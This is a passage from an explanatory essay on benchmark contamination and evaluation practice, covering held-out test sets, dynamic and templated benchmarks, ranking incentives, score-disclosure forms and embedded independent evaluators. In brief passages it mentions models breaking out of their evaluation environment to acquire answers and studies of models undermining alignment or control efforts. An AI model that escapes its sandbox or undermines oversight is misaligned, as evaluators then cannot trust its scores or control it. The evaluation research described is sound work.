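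Authors can keep most of the benefits of openness by publishing most of a benchmark and holding back a random sample. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on second-language teaching, publishes 1,000 tasks with reference answers and a canary string. Its creators have committed to withholding a matching set for future contamination audits. A model that has learned the public answers should do worse on the withheld items than on the public ones. *Excess Separability* recommends that all benchmark authors set aside such a sample at the start. If they choose it at random, the two parts will be equally difficult on average. That is hard to achieve by writing a matching test years later, as with GSM1k.

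The held-back sample has to be fairly large. With 1,000 public items and 200 private ones, if a model's true accuracy is 80% on both sets, the gap between its two scores has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so an auditor could reliably detect only inflation well above 6 points. Each audit of a commercial model also sends the private items to its developer, so the sample can't stay secret indefinitely.

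## Replacing and regenerating test items

Since even private items leak with use, a dynamic benchmark replaces, regenerates or alters its items over time. Its designers can take questions from material newer than the model, generate them from templates or programs, or have people or other models write questions intended to be hard for current systems. Memorised answers then help less, but scores from different versions become harder to compare.

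### Questions newer than the model

LiveBench takes many of its questions from recent competitions, news articles, datasets and scientific papers. In one task, a program inserts spelling mistakes into the abstract of a new paper, and the model has to restore the original. The original abstract is the answer key, so grading requires neither a person nor an LLM judge.

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace an average of one-sixth of the questions in *LiveBench* each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole test would turn over in about six months. They also planned to withhold new questions for a month, which would keep about a sixth of the test private at any time.

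The models' ranking hardly changed over the first two updates, with a correlation above 0.997 between successive versions. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because most of the questions stayed the same. The first update only added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. Average scores for the same models fell by about 1.2% over the two updates. White and colleagues take this as a sign that the test had become harder, but scores would also fall if models lost the benefit of leaked questions.

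LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from competition websites and records when each one appeared. An evaluator can test a model only on problems published after its training cutoff, or compare its scores on problems from before and after that date. White and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores were much lower on Codeforces problems published after the cutoff. Among problems from before the cutoff, models did better on those that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub.

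A drop at the cutoff could also mean that the later problems are harder, so the evaluator needs a second model for comparison. Suppose one model's training data ends in December 2024, and it solves 60% of the problems from 2024 and 45% of those from 2025. Another model, whose training data runs to the end of 2025, solves 62% and 57%. The second model's scores suggest that the 2025 problems are about five points harder, which leaves ten points of the first model's drop unexplained. This estimate is approximate, since older problems have had more time to spread across the web.

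A benchmark that relies on new problems also has to keep adding them. As of July 2026, LiveCodeBench's latest public release held 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. A model with more recent training data could have seen any of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists LiveCodeBench among its legacy evaluations.

LiveBench is still active but has changed a lot. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) describes LiveBench 2.0 as seven sets of tasks, five of them for agents, with new questions in every release. Gemini 4 Neon led in November 2026 with 87.4%. The best score in White and colleagues' paper was 64.7%, but the two scores come from largely different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure two years of progress.

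A recent date doesn't guarantee a new question either. Chen and colleagues point out that competitions sometimes reuse problems and that the makers of such benchmarks often don't verify their items. An agent with web access can also look up the answer to a question published last week.

### What a template can generate

A template produces new items without waiting for new material. An invented example is:

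"[Name] buys *n* boxes of [objects]. Each box holds *m*. [Name] gives *g* of them away. How many [objects] does [name] have left?"

The answer is *nm* − *g*. With 4 boxes of 12 pencils and 5 given away, it is 43. If *n* runs from 2 to 9, *m* from 10 to 20 and *g* from 1 to 9, there are 8 × 11 × 9 = 792 combinations of numbers. Twenty names and five kinds of object bring the total to 79,200 distinct questions.

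A model that has memorised a few hundred of these questions will rarely be tested on one of them again. But a model trained on them can learn to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third, which solves all 79,200. That rule would fail if a friend gave the buyer five more pencils, or if the question mentioned first that two of the boxes were red. Longer lists of names would not prevent this, because the arithmetic would stay the same.

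Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 test questions from GSM8K into templates like this. For each, they listed the variables, the allowed values and any conditions, such as divisibility when the answer must be a whole number. A program checked that the original values produced the original answer, and people read ten generated questions per template. After testing the models, they also re-examined every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

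GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on 50 versions of a 100-question math test. Changing only the names in the questions made little difference to the average score. Changing the numbers lowered it more, and changing both lowered it further. Scores also fell as questions gained clauses that required more reasoning. The largest losses, up to 65%, came from adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark, in a question about counting pencils, that five of them were shorter than the rest.

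Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the generated ones, which the researchers consider a possible sign of contamination. But the drop in score on the generated questions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

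### How much of the change is chance

The group also found it notable that one model's score varied so much between sets that differed only in names and numbers. Across the 50 sets, the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that chance alone would produce variation of this size.

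A short calculation supports them. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores are typically about 18 points apart. The observed gaps are smaller, as one would expect if the models always answered some templates correctly and always failed others.

The variation shows that models solved some templates with one set of numbers and failed them with another. A student who makes occasional slips would do the same, so the variation isn't evidence that the models can't reason.

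The drop in scores from the original questions has a similar problem. Each model's original score comes from only 100 questions, so a difference of three or four points could be luck. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that most of the drops were not statistically significant. The agreement among 21 models seems more persuasive, but all of them answered the same 100 originals. If those had slightly easier numbers than the generated versions, nearly every model would show a drop.

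Chance can't explain a loss of 65% after adding an irrelevant clause, but some of the loss may come from a reasonable assumption that a mathematics problem includes only relevant information. The results are for models from 2024, and researchers have since adapted the templates for newer tests. *LPDS* (2026), for example, uses longer lists of names and objects but keeps the original number ranges.

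*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests newer models by changing the programming language instead of the numbers. It gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands, the best result was 11.2%. The models solved only problems from the easiest of four levels in these languages, and adding three worked examples raised the average by 0.8 points.

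Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to unfamiliarity, since Python has over 300 times as many public projects as even the most common of the five languages. But the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose, and a good Python programmer would struggle with them too. The test shows that skill in Python did not carry over, but it can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

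### Questions written against current models

Researchers at Facebook launched Dynabench in 2020. It let people write questions in a browser to fool a current model, as annotators had done for Adversarial NLI. When the model got a question wrong, other people checked that the question was sound. Developers could train a better model on the results, and the question writers would then try to fool that one. The industry consortium MLCommons later took over the platform.

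As with adversarial filtering, the choice of model affects which questions are kept. Collecting new questions also takes more effort as models improve, because fewer people can write one that the best models get wrong.

Later projects use language models to write the questions. Chen and colleagues describe several that work like an interview. TreeEval starts with a question on some topic, then chooses the next subtopic and question based on the answer. Others ask the model being tested to explain or correct what it has just written, so a memorised answer to the opening question is of limited use. However, the interviewing model often writes the questions and also grades the answers, so its mistakes affect both. Two models may also receive interviews of different difficulty.

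Generated questions need checking too. LatestEval has a language model write reading-comprehension questions about news and other recent texts, and human reviewers found that about 10% of the questions were unanswerable or unfaithful to the text.

### Six criteria for a dynamic benchmark

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for judging these designs and rate 22 benchmarks against them. The table lists some of the benchmarks they rate as having no support for at least one criterion.

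| Criterion | What it requires | Examples rated as having no support |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The reference answers to new items are right | DARG |
| Scalability | Each unit of cost produces many items | LiveBench, GSM-Symbolic |
| Collision | Different versions share few items | LiveBench, LiveCodeBench |
| Stable difficulty | Versions are equally complex | LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, LatestEval |
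| Diversity | Items differ from the originals and between versions | LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, LatestEval |
| Interpretability | People can follow how the items were made | Dynabench, TreeEval |

DARG uses a language model to extract the reasoning steps from an existing question, then uses rules to change them. Every design that Chen and colleagues class as relying on language models fails on interpretability. They put Dynabench in that group, although people wrote its questions.

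If *D*ᵢ and *D*ⱼ are two versions of a benchmark made from an original set *D*, then

collision rate = average over all pairs of (number of items in both *D*ᵢ and *D*ⱼ / number of items in *D*)

This helps explain LiveBench's rating. If each update replaces a sixth of the items, two successive versions share five-sixths, a collision rate of 83%. LiveCodeBench's releases are cumulative, so each one contains the earlier problems unless the evaluator filters by date. By contrast, *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues) draws its tests from a private bank of 220,000 questions. Two random draws of 1,000 questions would share four or five on average.

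A second measure, repeat trials, is the expected number of versions someone would have to generate before every item in a given version had appeared again. For a benchmark with 100 templates like the one about boxes, and one question from each per version, repeat trials would be about 410,000 and the collision rate about 1 in 79,200. Yet a model that had learned the 100 formulas would get every question right. The measures don't reflect this because they count identical questions, not questions that share a method.

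The formula for stable difficulty is also incomplete, because it measures only the variance in complexity between versions. It is meant to help users tell whether a lower score reflects contamination or a harder test, but if every new version were harder than the original by the same amount, the variance would be zero and scores would still drop. An evaluator who wants to compare new scores with old ones has to measure the original's difficulty too.

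### Whether rewriting a test works

Rewriting an existing benchmark is cheaper than writing a new one, but the rewritten test should resist contamination and still measure the same thing. Yifan Sun and colleagues tested both in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), using 20 rewriting strategies, ten models and five benchmarks. They deliberately trained the models on the original test items in two different ways, and compared results question by question:

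- Fidelity is the extent to which an uncontaminated model gets the same questions right and wrong before and after the rewriting.
- Contamination resistance is the extent to which a model's results on the rewritten test stay the same after it has trained on the original.

Average scores can hide large changes in which questions a model gets right. A clean model could get 60 of 100 questions right on both versions even if 30 of its results changed, 15 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right.

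No strategy significantly improved resistance over the unchanged test across all five benchmarks, and none combined high resistance with high fidelity. The extremes show why the two are hard to combine. An unchanged test has perfect fidelity but no added protection, while a set of unrelated questions would protect against the leak but measure something else. The result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that training on reworded items raises scores on the originals.

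Rewriting may help more in practice than it does against deliberate training on a test, because most accidental leaks are less severe. Low fidelity may also reflect an unreliable model rather than a faulty rewrite, if the model changes its answer when only the names or the order of the options change. GSM-Symbolic treats such changes as a finding about the model, whereas Sun and colleagues' measure counts them against the rewriting.

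### Comparing scores from different tests

In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, in fourth place. Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that Kimi lost that place about a week later because the index had changed. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the index, had added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. Kimi's distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

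Dropping easy items can widen the gap between two models' scores even when none of their answers change. One of the upgraded tests, CritPt v2, has 70 physics questions, but the index omits the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi scored 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models also solved the 30 omitted questions, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 69%, a gap of 15 points.

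Scores are therefore comparable only within one version, and Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page describes each release as a fixed set of tasks. To compare versions, testers can keep some common items, called anchors. Suppose last year's best model scored 60% on the anchors, and this year's scores 75% on the same anchors and 60% on the new items. The higher anchor score suggests that models have improved and the new items are harder, even though the score on the new items is no higher than last year's 60%.

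Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, turns this reasoning into a calculation. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty *b*, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

Arena uses the same kind of formula for its ratings, with an opposing model in place of the item. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, and the anchors put both versions on one scale.

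In the example, if the items within each group are equally difficult, last year's model had odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, of answering an anchor correctly. This year's model has odds of 75 to 25, or 3, twice as high. Its odds on the new items are 1.5, a score of 60%, so last year's model should have odds of about 0.75 on them, a score of 43%. The estimated improvement on the new items is 17 points.

Anchors stay in use longest, so they have the most time to leak. If this year's model had memorised some of them, the calculation would overstate both its progress and the difficulty of the new items. Testers can keep the anchors private and look for any that suddenly become much easier than the rest. They can also avoid anchors by running old models on the new items, as long as those models remain available. White and colleagues planned to retest 40 to 50 models at each LiveBench update, which let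 them measure the 1.2% fall.

The simple formula also assumes that one ability explains all the results, which is doubtful for a test that mixes programming with general knowledge. Several organisations nevertheless each publish a single scale for tracking progress. Examples are Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* and a new Progress Index from Artificial Analysis.

Contamination can distort the distances between models on such a scale without changing their order. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a response model to combine 4,605 benchmark scores and estimate how fast AI prices were falling for a given level of quality. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly a halving. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking (correlation 0.998) but moved the price estimate by 0.49 log points a year.

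## Changing the incentives and the reporting of scores

New or hidden questions don't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar ones. An organiser can accept that developers will practise for the test, and try to reduce the advantage it gives them. One option is to use a ranking rule such as mean win rate. Gordienko and colleagues found that this rule forces a developer to train on most of the tasks. Another option is to give every model the same practice.

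### Tune-before-test

Zhang and colleagues call their version of this train-before-test, though later work calls it tune-before-test. The evaluator needs a benchmark that comes with training questions, and then does the following for each model:

1. Fine-tune the model on the training questions, keeping some of them back. Zhang and colleagues made five passes through the data, and repeated this with three different learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model.
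2. Keep the version that does best on the questions held back.
3. Score that version on the test set.

Suppose model A scores 70% on a physics benchmark and model B scores 66%, but A's developer trained it on far more multiple-choice physics. After both models train on the same 5,000 practice questions, A might score 72% and B 76%, because A's original lead came from its extra practice.

Equal practice raised the average agreement between model rankings on the group's 24 benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, measured by Kendall's τ. At 0.76, two benchmarks rank only about one pair of models in eight in opposite order. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

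Fine-tuning itself could also have made the rankings agree. To check, the group measured how well each model, before any fine-tuning, predicted ordinary text written after its release, such as new Wikipedia articles. For models without instruction training, the ranking on this measure closely matched the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so fine-tuning seems to have revealed a difference that already existed. Instruction training changes how models predict ordinary text, and the match was much weaker for models that had already received it (τ = 0.51).

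The average of 0.76 may be somewhat inflated, because the group left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Equal practice also doesn't erase leaked answers that a model has memorised, so that model could keep its advantage.

Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, so *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a single example from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning on the test questions. The reward favours the answer the model gives most often, so the training doesn't use the answer key. This brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA about as close together as ordinary fine-tuning did.

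Both methods require the evaluator to train the model, and some companies make that difficult or impossible. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for this and hope the method will encourage them to allow it. Until they do, evaluators can't use it to determine which of the leading closed models is better. The largest model in the experiment had 14 billion parameters, so it is also uncertain how much equal practice would change the ranking of much larger models.

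Even where the method works, it identifies the model that would be best after adaptation. That is useful to a company choosing a model to fine-tune. A hospital that plans to use a chatbot as sold needs the ordinary score, and may benefit from the developer's extra training for the benchmark if its questions resemble the benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues recommend using both measures.

### When it pays to overtake a rival

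Equal practice may also discourage developers from training for the benchmark in the first place. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study this with a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. The benchmark's designer announces how much tuning, Δ, every model will receive. Each developer then chooses an amount of extra benchmark-specific training, *e*, without knowing what the others will choose. A developer's payoff is

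payoff = reward for the model's rank − cost of *e*

and the model's score depends on its ability, θ, and its total practice, Δ + *e*.

The model makes several assumptions:

- Ability is a single fixed number. The developers know everyone's, but the designer doesn't.
- With equal practice, the more able model scores higher.
- Practice has diminishing returns, and a weaker model finds it no easier to catch up at higher scores.
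- Each additional unit of practice costs at least as much as the last.
- Scores contain no random error.

An equilibrium is a set of choices that no developer could improve on by changing only its own. Chen and colleagues prove that if one exists, the models rank in order of ability. If ties go to the more able model, the only possible equilibrium is for nobody to do any extra training. It exists if, for every model below first place,

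cost of overtaking the model just above ≥ extra reward for the higher rank

If this fails for even one pair of neighbours, there is no equilibrium.

For example, suppose model A is slightly better than model B, first place is worth $10 million more than second, and B's developer can overtake A by spending $1 million on extra training. It will do so, and A's developer will then pay to retake the lead. If A's developer spends so much that B's developer gives up, A's developer no longer needs the extra training and would do better to cut it. But then B's developer can cheaply overtake A again, so no combination of budgets is stable.

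Tuning every model first makes overtaking more expensive, because the easy gains from practice have already been made. With enough tuning, overtaking A would cost B's developer more than $10 million, and neither developer would have a reason to train further. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest amount of tuning that removes this incentive for every pair of neighbouring models.

The condition also implies that benchmarks are most at risk when scores are close together, because overtaking a rival then takes little effort. This happens both on nearly solved benchmarks and on new ones that are very hard for every model. Large differences in reward between neighbouring ranks make the problem worse, as when only first place attracts customers. (The paper blames flat rewards in one passage, but its theorem implies the opposite.) A designer can't do much about the rewards, since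 customers and the press largely determine them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium. They prove this only for cases where a higher rank is worth more than it costs, and they didn't measure what a rank is worth to any real developer. That condition seems likely to hold near the top of a crowded leaderboard, where a few tenths of a point can decide first place.

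To estimate the effect of tuning, they trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on the pronoun benchmark WinoGrande, using size as a stand-in for ability, and fitted a curve to each model's scores. Without any tuning, 18 extra training steps would change the ranking. If the evaluator first tuned every model for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take another 384,668 steps. The second figure relies on extending the curves more than a hundred times beyond the data, so it is useful only for the direction and rough scale of the change. The models also came from one developer and had probably been prepared similarly, whereas real competitors prepare differently.

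Developers in the game can't spend money on making a model more able, so it can't show whether tuning would move money from benchmark practice to real improvement. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) includes both kinds of investment and also lets companies try to influence what a benchmark covers. The incentive to influence coverage grows with the stakes attached to the scores. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), developers divide their investment between different skills. In the study's data, some developers kept distinct strengths while the top scores moved closer together. A developer needs the least investment to overtake a rival when scores are close.

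### A disclosure form for one score

People who use a closed model as sold can't rely on tuning, so they need to know how the evaluator obtained the score. Developers often don't publish enough to tell. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found in *Position* (2025) that most models have no public figures on how much test data was in their training data.

In August 2026 Angulo and colleagues proposed a short form to accompany each published score. It has four fields:

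- *Strata* gives separate results for parts of the test, because an average can hide a serious weakness.
- *Elicitation budget* records the harness and its version, the computing or token limit, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator turned several attempts into one result.
- *Contamination controls* has a separate entry for each of the group's five types of contamination: "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
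- *Regeneration* records whether someone else could generate new questions of the same kind.

Suppose, for example, that an open model scores 71% on a private test of 400 physics questions. The evaluator runs the model on its own computers and lets it use Python.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strata | Four topics chosen by the test's authors, 100 questions each: mechanics 82% (±8), electricity 75% (±8), gases 68% (±9), optics 59% (±10) |
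| Elicitation budget | Public harness, version 2.1; Python but no web access; 20,000 tokens per attempt; three attempts, with the majority answer counting |
| Direct contamination | Controlled: the questions have never left the evaluator's computers |
| Derivative contamination | Not controlled: the authors adapted problems from public textbooks |
| Temporal contamination | Not applicable: no later event could reveal the answers |
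| Distributional contamination | Unknown, not assessed: nobody tested the model with changed numbers or wording |
| Acquired contamination | Unknown: the evaluator cut off the network, checked the files and read the transcripts, but did not monitor whether the model broke out of its environment |
| Regeneration | Fixed set of questions; no published method for generating more |

The form shows that the model may have recalled some textbook problems and that optics is its weakest topic. The rules allow "controlled" for acquired contamination only if the evaluator also monitored the environment's boundary, so the form's entry follows the rules, though it may seem harsh. An example record by Angulo and colleagues does not meet this requirement either, and the software that checks completed forms flags it.

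An "unknown" entry should include a reason. The information may be impossible to verify, the evaluator may not have checked, or the developer may be keeping it confidential. Evaluators can usually check for distributional and acquired contamination themselves, but checking for the other three types often requires information about the training data that only the developer has.

### How much current documents disclose

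Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check how much of this information evaluators already publish. The coders read system cards, benchmark papers and independent reports, looking at what each disclosed about its first capability score. Of the 38 documents in the final count, 39% gave separate results for parts of the test. At least some information about the elicitation budget appeared in 92%, and 13% reported it fully. To count as full, a report only needed to identify the harness and give two of the other four details.

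No document addressed all five types of contamination. Only 5% fully reported controls against direct contamination, and none did so for derivative contamination. System cards reported elicitation budgets less often than benchmark papers did, contrary to the group's expectation. A system card may cover dozens of evaluations in limited space, and a review that covers only the first score could miss a later one that is better documented.

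The two coders often disagreed. Their agreement on the eight kinds of information ranged from 0 to 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one coder repeated some of the work, their agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.84. Some of the low scores are misleading, because nearly every document lacked the information, and scores on this scale can be low when almost all the answers are the same, even if the coders mostly agree. But the coders gave the same answer on acquired contamination for only 55% of documents, and they often disagreed about whether it applied.

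One author, who had not coded any documents, settled the disagreements. The 13% is a rough estimate, since the coders had agreed on the elicitation budget in fewer than half of the documents. The finding that no document covered all five types is more reliable, because so few covered even one. Filling in the form should be easier than coding someone else's document, since evaluators know which harness they used. Angulo and colleagues have not yet tested this, or whether readers understand the completed form.

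### Evaluation Cards and audit trails

Evaluators may not adopt a form they must fill in by hand. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) instead collect existing information automatically and turn it into a page for each model and benchmark. The pages show whether someone could repeat the evaluation, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other reported scores. A plain-language summary is available for non-technical readers. The cards show what information is missing but don't assign grades or pass marks.

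Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the evaluation was missing, such as the maximum output length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, the only reported scores came from a single party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups, although some of these differences could be due to chance.

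For 180 combinations scored by both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average. The true gap may be smaller, because the database could have missed settings that a developer mentioned only in a long document.

Evaluation Cards cover far more results than a handwritten form could, but they include little information about contamination. The two systems can work together, because Angulo and colleagues let an evaluator fill in the first two fields by referring to a card.

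Neither one shows which questions are faulty. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, what they did about leaks and which unstated requirements the tests enforce. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also publish a score for that part.

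Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task. If OpenAI had named the 200 Pro tasks that its agent review found broken, anyone could have recalculated models' scores on the other 531. Those scores would be more informative than an estimate of the highest score a model could reach legitimately.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on the company's Expert-SWE test and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but it disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how it was checked.

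### Who controls an outside evaluation

An outside evaluator can supply evidence that doesn't rely on the developer's word, but the evaluator's independence depends on the terms of the evaluation. If the developer chooses the questions, it can pick ones that suit its model. If the developer runs the test, it also controls the harness. If it can block publication, the public may see only the good results, as when a developer tests several versions on Arena and withdraws the worse ones.

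Recent arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly concern safety rather than product-launch scores, but they face the same issues. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its reports.

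Anthropic can still remove information from independent assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Readers know what METR concluded and that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence.

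*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a more limited programme that OpenAI began in November with METR and three other organisations. One of them, the research group Transluce, is spending six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These tests check for behaviour such as deception.

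Another, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to publicly explain the limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme and praises the choice of evaluators, but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

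### Whether disclosure punishes honesty

The main objection to disclosure is that a developer can lie. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify the entries on their form, and that a developer can write "controlled" in five places without evidence. An honest competitor that writes "not controlled" may then look worse, although its score is more trustworthy. If enough developers fill in the form carelessly, it could give readers false confidence, which Angulo and colleagues think would be worse than having no form.

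They reply in part that "unknown" lets an honest evaluator admit uncertainty with little downside and makes an empty field conspicuous. This helps only if readers hold an empty field against the developer. Leaderboard operators could penalize empty fields directly by listing only scores that come with a completed form.

A specific statement also gives readers something they can disprove. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 made an explicit claim about which ARC puzzles the model had trained on, and Anthropic later corrected it. If the card had not mentioned the training data, there would have been no claim to correct.

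Whether lying is profitable depends on the chance of getting caught. If a false entry brings a developer $10 million in extra sales and there is a 5% chance that someone exposes it, exposure would have to cost the developer more than $200 million to make lying unprofitable. If an evaluator inside the company could search the training data and raise that chance to 50%, a cost of just over $20 million would be enough.
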